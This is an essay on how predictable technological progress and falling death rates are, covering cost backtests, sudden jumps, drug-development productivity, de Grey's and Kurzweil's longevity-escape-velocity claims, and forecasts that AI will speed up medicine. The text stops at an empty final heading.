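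Few technologies improve that fast, and some don't improve at all. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compares three sources of electricity. Adjusted for inflation, the price of coal shows no long-term trend over 150 years, while nuclear power has become two or three times as expensive. The price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. Farmer and Lafond wanted to know whether someone who had seen only the early part of such a record could have predicted the rest.

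### Backtests on 53 technologies

"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" uses cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, polystyrene and Japanese beer, chosen mainly because the data were available. Its analysis covers only the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen, leaving out nuclear power, crude oil and corn. This selection makes technology look somewhat more predictable than it was, because a forecaster at the time could not have known which costs would go on to fall. Most of the 53 are industrial chemicals, and DNA sequencing is the only one from biology.

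Their model is a random walk with drift, which the Lee–Carter model also uses for the general level of mortality:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

where y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is a random shock. Farmer and Lafond therefore tested the assumption behind the standard mortality forecast on a much more varied set of records.

For each technology, they went back to an earlier year, estimated μ from the five yearly changes up to that year, and forecast the cost up to 20 years ahead. They repeated this for every possible starting year and got 6,391 forecasts, though many overlapped.

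The errors grew with time about as fast as the model predicted, but the squared errors were about twice what they would be if each year's shock were independent. Years of unusually fast progress tended to follow one another, as did slow years. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the model described well how often forecasts missed and by how much. In forecasts more than about eleven years ahead, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than predicted, but fewer records were long enough to test this.

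Their forecast for solar power has held up so far. They expected the price of a module to keep falling by about 10% a year, from $0.82 per watt in 2013 to about $0.30 in 2023. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the 2023 price at $0.26, though the two figures are adjusted for inflation to different base years.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law, which relates a product's cost to its total production so far, forecast costs only slightly better than assuming a steady yearly decline. The two methods usually erred in the same direction.

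### How fast the error grows

If yearly shocks are independent, the error of a forecast T years ahead, based on m past yearly changes, has the variance

s²(T + T²/m)

where s is the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term, T, comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from the past. Random shocks also affected the years that the forecaster used to estimate the drift, so the estimate is slightly wrong, and the forecast repeats that mistake every year. Over short periods the future shocks matter more, but once T exceeds m the error in the drift matters more.

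With 50 years of data and a forecast 50 years ahead, the variance is s²(50 + 50), so the standard error is ten times the typical yearly shock. The next table applies the formula to death rates. It assumes that yearly shocks are typically 2% and that a 10% difference in death rates changes life expectancy by about one year, following the Gompertz rule of thumb.

| Years ahead, from 50 years of data | Standard error, in yearly shocks | Standard error in life expectancy |
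|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 | 0.7 years |
| 25 | 6.1 | 1.2 years |
| 50 | 10.0 | 2.0 years |
| 100 | 17.3 | 3.5 years |

An error of two years after half a century would be very good. But the formula assumes that the drift never changes, and people who disagree about the future of medicine mostly disagree about whether it will change. Suppose death rates have been falling by 1% a year, and a breakthrough makes them fall by 3% a year. After 50 years, life expectancy would be about ten years higher than forecast, or five standard errors. Under the formula, the probability of an error that large is at most a few in a million. But the formula only covers the risk of measuring a constant drift badly, so this probability can't be used to judge how likely the breakthrough is.

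Farmer and Lafond reply that several of their records contain obvious trend breaks, and that their measured errors include the effects. The breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. This is a good argument for extrapolating over a decade or two, but it is weaker than it looks because a forecast 20 years ahead from only five yearly changes has a standard error ten times the standard deviation of a yearly shock (the variance is 20 + 400/5 = 100 times as large). With so much uncertainty, many trend breaks would look like ordinary random variation.

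The backtests also contain almost no evidence about long-range forecasts. Farmer and Lafond found similar results when they included every possible forecast, up to 73 years ahead, but only the record for American milk was long enough to test forecasts more than 34 years ahead.

### Sudden jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) looked for cases where extrapolation had failed badly, to learn whether artificial intelligence might advance abruptly. The researchers started with around ninety suggestions of abrupt technological change, many from people who answered questions on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019), and ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas.

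They measured each jump by how many years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Suppose a machine's output had been rising by 2 units a year and had reached 600, and five years later a new machine produced 800. At the earlier rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years, so the new machine arrived 95 years early.

Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of more than ten years ahead of the trend, and 15 had one of more than a hundred. The researchers judged that in 12 trends, earlier progress was clear enough for a jump of more than a hundred years to be a real departure. The most dramatic modern example is nuclear weapons, which released an amount of energy for their weight that was about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosives.

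These proportions don't apply to technology in general, because the researchers deliberately picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. They describe their results as a loose upper bound. Even in this sample, trends averaged only one large, clear jump per thousand years. At that rate, a trend would have about a 5% chance of one in the next 50 years.

The size of a jump also depends on which curve the researchers extended. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship size had been growing by a constant percentage each year, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if growth had been accelerating along a hyperbola, which also fits the data.

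Jumps were much more common in some kinds of measurement than in others.

| What the trend measures | Trends | With a jump of over 10 years | With a jump of over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product, such as the size of ships | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| A physical quantity, such as the intensity of light | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| How well a product does its job, such as cotton cleaned per worker | 6 | 2 | 0 |
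| Other measures, including deaths from syphilis | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The numbers are small, and some trends overlap because four of them measure the height of tall structures in different ways. Still, the pattern makes sense. An engineer with enough money can build one huge ship, but one project can rarely transform a result that depends on many products and people, as national death rates clearly do. If death rates have been falling by 1% a year, a jump equal to a hundred years of progress at that rate would require a sudden cut of 63%, which would add about ten years to life expectancy.

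Penicillin is the survey's only medical case. It cured syphilis, but American deaths from syphilis between 1916 and 2015 show no jump equal to ten or more years' progress. The survey doesn't explain this, but one likely reason is that syphilis usually kills many years after infection, when it has already done much of its damage.

Forecasts of very long lives also depend on a lasting change in pace, not just a jump. Some of the jumps in the survey were followed by such a change. For example, the highest temperature at which any material superconducts had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, but after a discovery in 1987 it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. A cure for one disease would normally produce only a jump, like the fall in American AIDS deaths in the late 1990s.

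### Cheaper sequencing, more expensive drugs

In medical research, the cost of DNA sequencing has fallen even faster than Moore's law would suggest. Reading one person's complete DNA cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022, according to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*. If the cost had halved every two years, as in Moore's law, it would still have been about $66,000 in 2022. The figures come from laboratories funded by the American government's genome institute, which collected them to manage its programmes, as Wetterstrand and LoTempio explain in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*. The well-known graph of these figures simplifies a good deal, but the very large fall in cost is not disputed.

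The cost of sequencing a genome was also hard to forecast. A new generation of machines made it drop abruptly in 2008, which no extension of the earlier trend would have predicted. Forecasters who waited for the new trend and extended it would have predicted too steep a fall. In Farmer and Lafond's data, which end in 2013, the cost fell by an average of 57% a year. At that pace, a genome would have cost about $2 by 2022, in 2001 prices, but the actual figure was a little over $300. By the error formula, the forecast missed by only about one and a half standard errors, because sequencing costs were so erratic that one standard error over nine years is a factor of 27.

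The cost of developing drugs, by contrast, rose over a longer period. Scannell, in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, reports that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving roughly every nine years. In 2012, Scannell and his colleagues named this trend Eroom's law, after Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards.

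| Trend | Period | Total change | Average yearly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of sequencing a genome | 2001–2022 | 190,000 times lower | −44% |
| New drugs per research dollar | 1950–2010 | about 100 times lower | −7% |
| American death rate, adjusted for age | 1960–2024 | nearly half as high | −1% |

Eroom's law stopped holding in about 2010. Until then, the FDA, the American drug regulator, had been approving 20 to 30 drugs a year. Approvals have roughly doubled since, with 46 novel drugs approved in 2025. Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* puts the industry's return on research at 7.0% in 2025, up from 4.3% in 2023, largely because of drugs for obesity, diabetes and Alzheimer's disease.

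It is less clear how far productivity has recovered. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) puts the cost of a new drug at over $3.5 billion and finds that a sustained turnaround "remains elusive", mainly because so many drugs fail late in testing. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of $6.1 billion. The newer drugs also tend to treat fewer people. Half of those approved in 2025 were for rare diseases, defined in the United States as those affecting fewer than 200,000 people. Preventing every death from a disease that kills 1,000 Americans a year would lower the national death rate by 0.03%.

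### Why better tools need not lower death rates

While drug research became less productive, sequencing improved, and chemists learned to test compounds far faster and to design them on computers. Scannell gives two main reasons why these advances didn't help more.

One explanation is competition from old drugs. When a drug's patent expires, it becomes much cheaper and works as well as before. More than 90% of American prescriptions are now for generic drugs, compared with about a third in 1994. A company has little reason to develop another blood pressure drug if it must beat several good ones that cost almost nothing. Research therefore moves to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where past methods have mostly failed. This explanation is much less gloomy for patients than for investors, because the old drugs continue to save lives.

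The other reason is that laboratory tests often fail to show which drugs will work in people. Improving the test can help more than testing many more compounds. Suppose the correlation between a compound's score in the laboratory and its effect in patients is 0.4, and both follow a normal distribution. The best scorer out of 100 compounds will then be, on average, 1.0 standard deviation better in patients than a typical compound. Testing 10,000 compounds raises this only to 1.5, while testing the original 100 with a correlation of 0.8 raises it to 2.0. Cheaper tools mostly let researchers test more compounds. Sequencing did improve the tests for some rare diseases with a simple genetic cause, and Scannell thinks this helps explain the rise in approvals since 2010.

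Baumgärtner and Farmer found that wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen. They therefore expect the cost of wind electricity to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour, however cheap turbines become. They forecast no such floor for solar power, because its other costs have been falling as fast as the cost of the panels.

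Testing in people is the hardest part of drug development to improve. Schuhmacher and colleagues report that drugs take eight to ten years to go from the first human trial to approval, and that only 14.3% of the drugs that leading companies tested between 2006 and 2022 were approved. Sequencing a genome for $500 rather than $95 million may help researchers choose a better drug, but they still have to wait to see how patients' diseases progress during a trial.

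These delays also mean it is too early to dismiss cheap sequencing. A drug takes 14 years on average to go from idea to market, so one conceived when sequencing costs collapsed in 2008 would have reached patients in about 2022. Doctors then take years or decades to learn how best to use a new drug, according to Scannell. Death rates up to 2024 could therefore show little of the benefit.

The fall in new drugs per research dollar was no better a guide to mortality than the fall in sequencing costs. Death rates fell by nearly half after 1960, though a forecaster who knew then that each research dollar would soon produce far fewer drugs might have expected them to stop falling. They kept falling partly because companies spent so much more on research that the number of new drugs held steady, and partly because people smoked less and doctors made better use of older treatments.

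Forecasters who expect cheaper research tools to lengthen lives, including those who predict that AI will speed up medicine, therefore need to say which step between laboratory research and lower death rates will change. A tool that reliably predicted which drugs work in people would be a much better reason to expect faster progress than another thousandfold fall in the cost of sequencing.

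## The claim that medicine could outrun ageing

Aubrey de Grey expects a break with past trends when doctors can repair the damage that ageing does to the body. In a 2004 article, he argued that the first repairs could be crude, as long as researchers then improved them faster than the patients aged. Some of those patients might live for a thousand years, even if no single treatment added more than a few decades.

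### A sequence of repairs

In 2004, most researchers who hoped to lengthen life wanted to slow ageing. Rodents live longer when they eat less, so they looked for drugs that would have the same effect in people, and often predicted a gain of about 20%. De Grey expected a much smaller gain, because he thought long-lived species would gain only about as many months as short-lived ones. He proposed instead to repair damage that had already built up. He listed seven kinds, including lost cells, mutations, and waste that collects inside and between cells, and suggested a treatment for each.

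*Modest and dramatic human life extension* (De Grey, 2006) describes what would happen if treatments removed about half of each kind of damage from people with roughly 25 years left to live. Their bodies would become 15 to 20 years younger and then age at about half the previous rate, so they would take 30 years to return to the condition they started in. With no further progress, they would die about 40 years later than they otherwise would have. But researchers would have had 30 years to improve the treatments. A second round could remove some of the damage that the first had left, and De Grey sees no reason why this cycle should end.

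His argument requires only that treatments keep getting better, and he doesn't claim that anyone would stop accumulating damage. In a discussion under Fight Aging!'s *Where Does the 5000 Year Life Span Figure Come From?* (2004), he called treatments that removed every harmful change "fantastically far off".

Medicine has never come close to giving people who are already middle-aged the first 30 years of gain, which de Grey calls modest. By the shift formula, making people 15 to 20 years younger would cut their death rates by 78% to 86%, compared with about 20% for curing cancer. The first round of treatment would therefore have to prevent about as many deaths as eliminating all the diseases that Ashwin and colleagues class as ageing-related.

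### When a person's risk stops rising

Under the Gompertz law, the risk of death rises by a fraction b with each year of age. Suppose medical progress also lowers it at every age by a fraction r each year. Someone who is x years old today will be x + t after t years, and their risk will then be

h(t) = a · exp(b(x + t) − rt) = h(0) · exp((b − r)t)

where h(0) is their risk today. The person's own risk stops rising when r reaches b, and falls if r is higher. De Grey puts this threshold at about 10% a year. It may be slightly lower, because *Swimming with Wealthy Sharks* (2018) finds that death rates rise by 9.2% per year of age for American men with median incomes and by 8.6% for women. The derivation also treats b as fixed. *The Rhythm of Aging* (2025) supports this for the past, attributing gains in life expectancy to lower death rates and later ageing rather than to a change in the slope.

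By the Gompertz rule of thumb, if death rates fall by 1.5% a year, the survival curve moves towards higher ages by only about 0.15 of a year, or eight weeks, each year. If they fall by 10% a year, the curve moves by a full year every year, as fast as people age.

If death rates start falling by 10% a year and never stop, a 50-year-old with a 0.4% yearly risk of dying will face that same risk for life, because the fall offsets the rise in risk with age. When the risk is constant, the average remaining life is one divided by the risk, which here is 250 years. Someone a little over 80, with a risk of 5%, can expect only 20 more years. The next table compares these results with those for slower progress, using a b of 0.1 at all ages.

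| Yearly fall in death rates | Average years left, starting from a risk of 0.4% | Average years left, starting from a risk of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 9 |
| 1% | 30 | 10 |
| 5% | 44 | 12 |
| 8% | 75 | 15 |
| 10% | 250 | 20 |

Most of the gain comes close to the threshold. For the 50-year-old, speeding up the annual fall in death rates from zero to 5% adds 16 years of life on average, while speeding it up from 8% to 10% adds 175. The progress also has to last. If death rates fell by 10% a year for 20 years and then stopped falling, the 50-year-old would live another 45 years on average instead of 250. Forecasts of extremely long lives are therefore very sensitive to the assumed pace of progress, and they assume a pace far faster than any that demographers have measured over long periods.

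### Smigrodzki's objection

In 2005 Rafal Smigrodzki, a researcher who broadly supported de Grey's programme, pointed out that keeping the risk of death constant does little to help people who are already old. According to Fight Aging!'s *Rafal Smigrodzki on Actuarial Escape Velocity*, he argued that if progress only matched ageing, 50-year-olds would keep a 50-year-old's risk until all of them had died. Babies born into such a world could keep the very low risk of the young. People in their seventies would be much worse off than 50-year-olds, and he called the position of the very old hopeless. He thought a lucky few of the 50-year-olds might live for hundreds or thousands of years, but that most people over 30 in 2005 would need progress much faster than escape velocity to live that long.

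De Grey replied that the analysis was correct but that he had never expected the risk of death to stay constant. He predicted that even people who only just survived until the treatments arrived would return to the health and death risk of a young adult within a few decades.

Lowering an older person's risk of death to that of a 30-year-old would require much faster progress. American 30-year-olds have a 0.13% yearly risk of dying. For the 50-year-old in the example to reach that level in 30 years, r would have to be about 14%. For the person over 80, r would have to be about 22%, and a third of people in that position would die within those 30 years.

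De Grey's article was less clear than his reply. It said that if death rates fell by 10% a year indefinitely, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only 5 to 10 years younger than the first to reach 150. With risks frozen at American levels, a rough calculation gives a gap of about 25 years. Of the people alive at the start, a few in their mid-nineties might be lucky enough to reach 150, but hardly anyone over 70 would reach 1,000.

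Whether people could live for a thousand years also depends on the death rate of young adults. Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues (2026), in *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan*, calculate that if everyone kept the death rate of a Swiss 30-year-old, half would still be alive after 1,759 years. At the American rate of 0.13% a year, half would be dead after about 530 years.

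Efimov and colleagues then asked what would happen if medicine eliminated every part of ageing except the mutations that build up in the body's cells. In their model, the median lifespan would be between 146 and 194 years, mainly because neurons and heart muscle cells do not divide to replace those that mutations kill. De Grey had written that mutations unrelated to cancer accumulate too slowly to matter until people are several times older than anyone is today. But the model excludes large-scale cell replacement, and replacing lost cells is one of de Grey's seven treatments. The result is therefore stronger evidence that his plan needs cell replacement to work, even in the brain, than that the whole plan must fail.

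### Forecasting treatments instead of death rates

In *Extrapolaholics Anonymous* (2006), de Grey accused demographers of extrapolating recent trends without biological grounds. He wrote that actuaries usually admit their forecasts are uncertain, while demographers tend to defend theirs with arguments from biology, a field they know less well. He proposed forecasting lifespans by working out a plausible sequence of scientific advances and how society would respond to them. Using this method, he predicted that people born in the 21st century, and possibly some generations born in the 20th, would live more than 1,000 years on average.

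In November 2004, in the comments under Fight Aging!'s *Replying to S. Jay Olshansky*, de Grey wrote that forecasts for the next decade or two should start from a detailed analysis of present-day biology rather than from 20th-century death rates. Olshansky responded with the main difficulty, which is how to project the effects of technologies that do not yet exist. He asked for a specific model that government actuaries could use, but de Grey's next comment did not offer one.

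Chris Phoenix and de Grey later modelled ageing as accumulating damage in *A model of aging as accumulated damage matches observed mortality patterns* (2007). They report that the model closely reproduced the ages at which people die in populations well protected from other dangers. When they added repair treatments, a plausible rate of improvement extended life indefinitely once the treatments had passed a certain level of effectiveness. But many different models can reproduce the same ages at death, as Tsiatis proved for competing causes, so the good fit is weak evidence of what repair would do. An actuary also can't use the model to predict when treatments will become effective enough.

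De Grey himself relies on extrapolation to predict progress after the first success. He accepts that past technologies cannot be used to predict when that success will come, because they took such different lengths of time to develop. After it, he expects steady improvement, as happened with aircraft, computers and the fight against infectious disease. AIDS treatment is a less encouraging example, because the steep fall in American AIDS deaths stopped after about two years.

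Actuaries can treat rapid medical progress as a separate scenario even without a date or a probability for it. *The longevity dividend* compares the gradual gains that most actuarial models assume with a "leap" that extends healthy life long enough for better treatments to arrive. A pension fund can calculate what it would owe in each scenario, but it needs a probability for the leap to decide how much money to set aside.

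### What history can and cannot test

No population is known to have had death rates fall by 10% a year at all adult ages for long, except when recovering from wars, famines or epidemics. Even among Japanese women aged 80 to 100, death rates fell by only 3.3% a year early this century, a third of the 10% threshold. After 50 years of falling by 10% a year, death rates would be less than 1% of their starting level.

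The treatments would also have to work in old people, who often have several diseases at once and little time to wait. A drug takes eight to ten years to get from its first human trial to approval, and a 90-year-old has about a 14% chance of dying within a year.

Some biologists rejected the plan itself. Estep (2006), in *Preston Estep et al. Dissent*, called it pseudoscience unworthy of learned debate and said that more than two dozen scientific colleagues recognised its technical deficiencies. The dispute is about whether the proposed repairs would work in the body, which mortality statistics cannot settle.

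Olshansky once remarked that everyone who had tried to defeat ageing was dead. De Grey replied that every difficult technology fails until it first succeeds. This is true of the technologies that eventually worked, but alchemists who tried to turn lead into gold with chemicals never succeeded. A forecaster therefore can't tell from a history of failure whether success is near, far off or impossible.

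The better reply is that past medicine hardly tried to treat the causes of ageing. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century*, a response to Olshansky's 2024 evidence that gains had slowed, argues that an industry treating those causes should achieve much more than one treating only the consequences of ageing. This is a good reason to expect faster progress if such treatments succeed, but not a reason to choose 10% a year rather than 2%.

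Olshansky has also said that if a treatment promises 20 extra years, someone must show that people lived those 20 years. But convincing evidence of a large effect could come much sooner. Of 1,000 Americans aged 70, about 18 die within a year. If a treatment made them 20 years younger, only two or three would. A randomised trial with a few thousand people could detect that difference within a year or two, although researchers would need much longer to learn whether it lasted.

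Even that result would support only the first step of de Grey's argument. The cycle would also need a second treatment that worked on the damage the first had left in the same people. If everyone had reached escape velocity, it would also show up quickly in national statistics, because death rates at every age would be about 40% lower after five years, compared with 5% lower at the ordinary pace of 1% a year.

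### The mouse experiment

De Grey's most precise dated forecast was about mice. In 2004 he predicted that researchers would take healthy mice of a long-lived strain, already two-thirds of the way through their normal lifespan, and triple the time they had left. He gave this a high probability of happening within ten years, given funding of perhaps $100 million a year, but added that the timing could be badly wrong. He expected that this single result would persuade the public that ageing was treatable.

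In early 2023 his own organisation, the LEV Foundation, began a study with an easier goal. The aim was to add 12 months to both the average and the maximum lifespan of mice that normally live about 30 months. Treatment would start at about 18 months, so success would roughly double their remaining life rather than treble it.

LEV Foundation's *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation* gives the results for 1,000 mice, the last of which died in February 2025. The researchers combined four treatments:

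- rapamycin, a drug that alters metabolism
- a drug meant to kill worn-out cells
- gene therapy to lengthen the protective ends of chromosomes
- stem cells from young donors

Mice that received all four treatments lived longer on average than untreated mice, but the oldest did not live dramatically longer. The foundation called this a "qualified win" and acknowledged that it had not reached its goal.

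Among females, rapamycin alone worked almost as well as all four treatments together. Females that received only the other three did as well as the best groups for about a year, but then their survival dropped to the level of the untreated mice. The foundation concludes that the damage came back and that future mice will need repeated doses. Among males, the full combination did better than rapamycin alone, which is more encouraging for de Grey. Still, rapamycin mimics some effects of eating less, so one of the study's most effective treatments was a kind he expected to do little for people.

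De Grey can fairly say that nobody met his funding condition. When the foundation published its results, it was still looking for $5 million to start a second study of eight treatments in 2,000 mice. His forecast was therefore either wrong or never tested, and forecasters can't learn much from it without knowing which.

The dates he predicted for treatments in people have not passed yet. In 2004 he thought effective treatments would probably take at least 25 years and could take 100. In a 2006 essay he gave an even chance of the first treatments arriving within about 25 years, or by about 2030, if funding came soon. *Longevity escape velocity*, an online encyclopedia article, reports a later estimate of an even chance of escape velocity by the mid-to-late 2030s. But he also wrote in the 2006 essay that moving from mice to people might take a couple of decades. The mouse result has not been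 achieved yet, so if that is still right, the treatments will not reach people before the late 2040s.

### Kurzweil's dates

Ray Kurzweil, an American computer scientist known for his predictions about technology, expects escape velocity sooner. In 2018 he put it 10 to 12 years away, according to the same encyclopedia article. The book *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him telling an audience in 2024 that people who were "diligent" would reach it by 2029. By June 2026 his predicted date was 2032, according to The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?* (2026). Some reports in November 2026 still gave 2029, but they were repeating the 2024 talk.

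Kurzweil's predicted date has moved two to four years later in eight years, so he is not simply predicting that success is always a decade away. But in Fortune he wrote that "the most diligent and informed people" would reach that point by around 2030. That qualification makes the forecast harder to check, because national death rates might hardly change if only a small group succeeded.

When someone asked in 2024 whether anyone in the audience would live for 500 years, Kurzweil answered, "Absolutely." This would follow if he were right about when medicine will outrun ageing, because an American whose yearly risk of death stayed at its level at age 40 would have about a one-in-three chance of living another 500 years. But it is doubtful whether the risk will ever stop rising with age.

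*Учений прогнозує значне подовження тривалості життя людини* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал, reports Kurzweil's claim that research already gives people back about four months for every year they live. Record life expectancy for women rose by less than two months a year between 2009 and 2019. That pace would have to increase more than sixfold to reach a gain of one year per year by 2032.

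The same report uses Social Security Administration figures to explain Kurzweil's forecast. American men of 60 have 21.79 years left on average, and men of 61 have 21.04. At escape velocity, this official life expectancy would no longer fall as a man grew older. It would also be far too low, because it is calculated from current death rates at each age. The two figures imply that a man of 60 has about a 1.2% risk of dying within a year, and if his yearly risk stayed at that level, he would live about 85 more years on average.

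Kurzweil is optimistic because he expects artificial intelligence to examine millions of possible drugs, simulate how the body works and suggest treatments much faster than laboratories can (Gefen, 2026, *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*). Screening more drugs would help only a little, for the reasons Scannell gives, but reliable simulations would help much more and might also shorten the trials.

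Unless trials get shorter, most treatments in general use by 2032 should already be in human testing. Gefen finds that most of the work is still in cells, animals or early human studies, and much of it concerns particular diseases rather than ageing in general. Contrary Research (2026), which publishes research for investors, reports that scientists had rejuvenated mice by June 2026 but nobody had verifiably tested rejuvenation in humans. Olshansky called escape velocity "voodoo demography" in Popular Mechanics in November 2026, though he still thinks research into slowing ageing is worth doing.

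### Cures that arrive just in time

The argument in Steele's (2026) *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)* is more cautious than the title suggests. Steele argues that each person only needs a treatment for whatever would kill them next, so medicine doesn't have to cure everything at once. He imagines a child of the 1950s who escapes polio because of a new vaccine, avoids a heart attack in the 2000s because of statins, and benefits from a new cancer treatment in the 2020s.

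Such rescues are part of the reason Americans born in 1940 are living longer than that year's period life table implied. But they have not brought anyone near escape velocity, and Vaupel and Yashin found that each rescue tends to add fewer years than the one before.

Steele also argues that most people have time to wait for medicine to advance. The average person worldwide is about 30 and has a little over 40 years left, while the average person in a rich country is about 40 and has a similar time left. "A lot can happen in 40 years," Steele writes, citing predictions by Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis that AI will greatly speed up medicine. But American life expectancy rose by only about four years between 1985 and 2024. Steele accepts that progress is not automatic and that gains have slowed in the leading countries. If current trends continue, Steele expects only a few extra years.

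How much longer a 40-year-old would live depends heavily on when escape velocity arrives. The next table assumes that American death rates fall by 1% a year until then, and that each person's yearly risk of death stays constant afterwards.

| Escape velocity begins | Age of someone who was 40 in 2026 | Chance of living until then | Average years left from then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 50 | 97% | about 280 |
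| 2046 | 60 | 93% | about 140 |
| 2056 | 70 | 84% | about 75 |
| 2066 | 80 | 69% | about 32 |

Steele's argument requires most 40-year-olds to live to see escape velocity, and they would even if it took 40 years to arrive. But each decade of delay would roughly halve the years survivors had left. Those who were 80 when it arrived would live to about 112 on average, unless treatments also made them younger.

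## The 1,400-year life expectancy in arguments about superintelligence

The AI predictions that Steele cites are about the speed of research, and they come from people who build the technology. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known one in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expects powerful AI to deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) assumes in the main example of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people who survive the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, live another 1,400 years on average.

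### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks better researchers could make many more, because the same few people often make several and some discoveries came much later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Most such discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI systems could work on many at once. Amodei guesses that AI would speed up discovery at least tenfold.

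Amodei doubts that AI could speed up biology a hundredfold, because cells take days or weeks to grow, animal studies take months, and human studies take years. Many biologists also object that biological data are often poor, and that AI can analyse data but can't improve them. Amodei replies that AI would do everything a biologist does, including designing experiments and directing the robots or people who carry them out. This answers the objection about data well, but the cells would still need time to grow.

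*Machines of Loving Grace* attributes much of the slowness of clinical trials to weak drugs. Researchers need a huge trial to show that a cancer drug adds a few months of life, but a much smaller one if the drug works very well. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks a drug could go through the whole process in about a year. This is plausible for a treatment with a very large effect on death rates, but less so for treatments that slow ageing, which take decades to show their full effect. Amodei hopes better laboratory models or simulations will shorten that wait. At Davos in January 2025 he still named the physical world and bureaucracy as the main obstacles, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*.

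He worries less about adoption, because doctors and patients generally use new medicines once they exist. But worldwide AIDS deaths did not peak until eight years after an effective combination of drugs arrived, and most people without diabetes who start weight-loss injections stop within a year.

Amodei also predicts that life expectancy could double to 150. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease* quotes him as reasoning that life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the 20th century, so another doubling would be "on trend". But that rise was also a gain of 35 years, and repeating it would give 110. Much of the rise came from preventing child deaths, and rich countries can't repeat that gain because so few children die there now.

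The trend in death rates gives a much lower figure. If death rates fell by 1% a year for a century, as they have in the United States, life expectancy would rise by about ten years. If the same progress took only a decade, the gain would come sooner but would still be about ten years. By the shift formula, adding 75 years would require death rates to fall by more than 99.9%. Medicine might achieve that by stopping ageing, but the forecast would then depend on that breakthrough and not on the 20th-century trend.

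Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting the shapes of proteins, has made the narrower prediction that AI will halve the time it takes to discover a new medicine, according to an essay by Gordon Woo in the Society of Actuaries' *The Potential Impact of AI on Human Longevity* (2025). Woo thinks AI could halve the length of trials too. Drugs now take about 14 years to go from idea to market, so if both happened, each would arrive seven years earlier. If death rates were already falling by 1% a year, getting seven years of progress early would add about eight months to life expectancy. Death rates would then go back to falling by 1% a year, unless faster development also produced more drugs or better ones.

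### What actuaries would change

The Society of Actuaries published nine essays on how AI might lengthen lives and what that would mean for forecasts. Emily Dave, a longevity actuary, argues that models such as Lee–Carter project past conditions forward and would miss an abrupt change. She suggests forecasting each influence on death rates separately, as some forecasters already do with smoking and obesity, and adding AI to the list. Forecasters could measure AI's influence by, for example, the share of patients who benefit from AI-enabled treatments. Reinsurers forecast the effect of weight-loss drugs similarly, but they had trial results to start from. Dave accepts that her method relies more on judgement but thinks it could still be more reliable than extrapolation in this case.

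Actuaries would also have to decide whether to include such a forecast in an insurer's central assumption or only in the tests it uses to decide how much capital to hold against unlikely events. Kailan Shang offers three scenarios for such tests, in which life expectancy rises by 5, 10 or 20 years. By the shift formula, these require death rates to fall by 39%, 63% and 86%. Shang describes the mildest, five years gained over 20 to 30 years, as consistent with history. American life expectancy has risen at least that fast on average since 1900, but much of the rise came from lower child mortality. Gaining five years that quickly today would require death rates to fall by roughly 2% a year, about twice the average pace since 1900.

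Peik Hong Tan, a valuation actuary at Swiss Re, saw no clear evidence in 2025 that AI had lengthened lives. She recommends watching for earlier signs, such as fewer diseases found at a late stage and more successful operations. She also advises conservative assumptions, which means expecting less progress when pricing life insurance and more when pricing annuities.

Two of the essays estimate the size of the effect. Woo thinks American life expectancy might rise by five years between 2030 and 2055, compared with 3.3 years between 1990 and 2015. Health economists attributed 35% of the earlier gain to drugs. Doubling that contribution would raise the total to about 4.5 years, so Woo's forecast also depends on faster progress in public health.

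Nate Worrell and Lisanne Horvat-Gitsels, who work for the financial analysis firm Moody's, simulated the future 100,000 times. They chose an optimistic scenario for each of five sources of progress, including medical treatment and healthier habits. Together these raised the median forecast of remaining life at age 50 from 33.7 to 35.9 years for men, and from 35.2 to 37.4 for women. The gain of 2.2 years is about what a cure for cancer would add. But several of the scenarios came from the optimistic end of the model's existing range. For regenerative medicine, they assumed that 50 years of expected progress would take 37. The simulation therefore shows how much good luck within that range would add to life expectancy, but not how far AI could take medicine beyond it.

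### Where the 1,400 years come from

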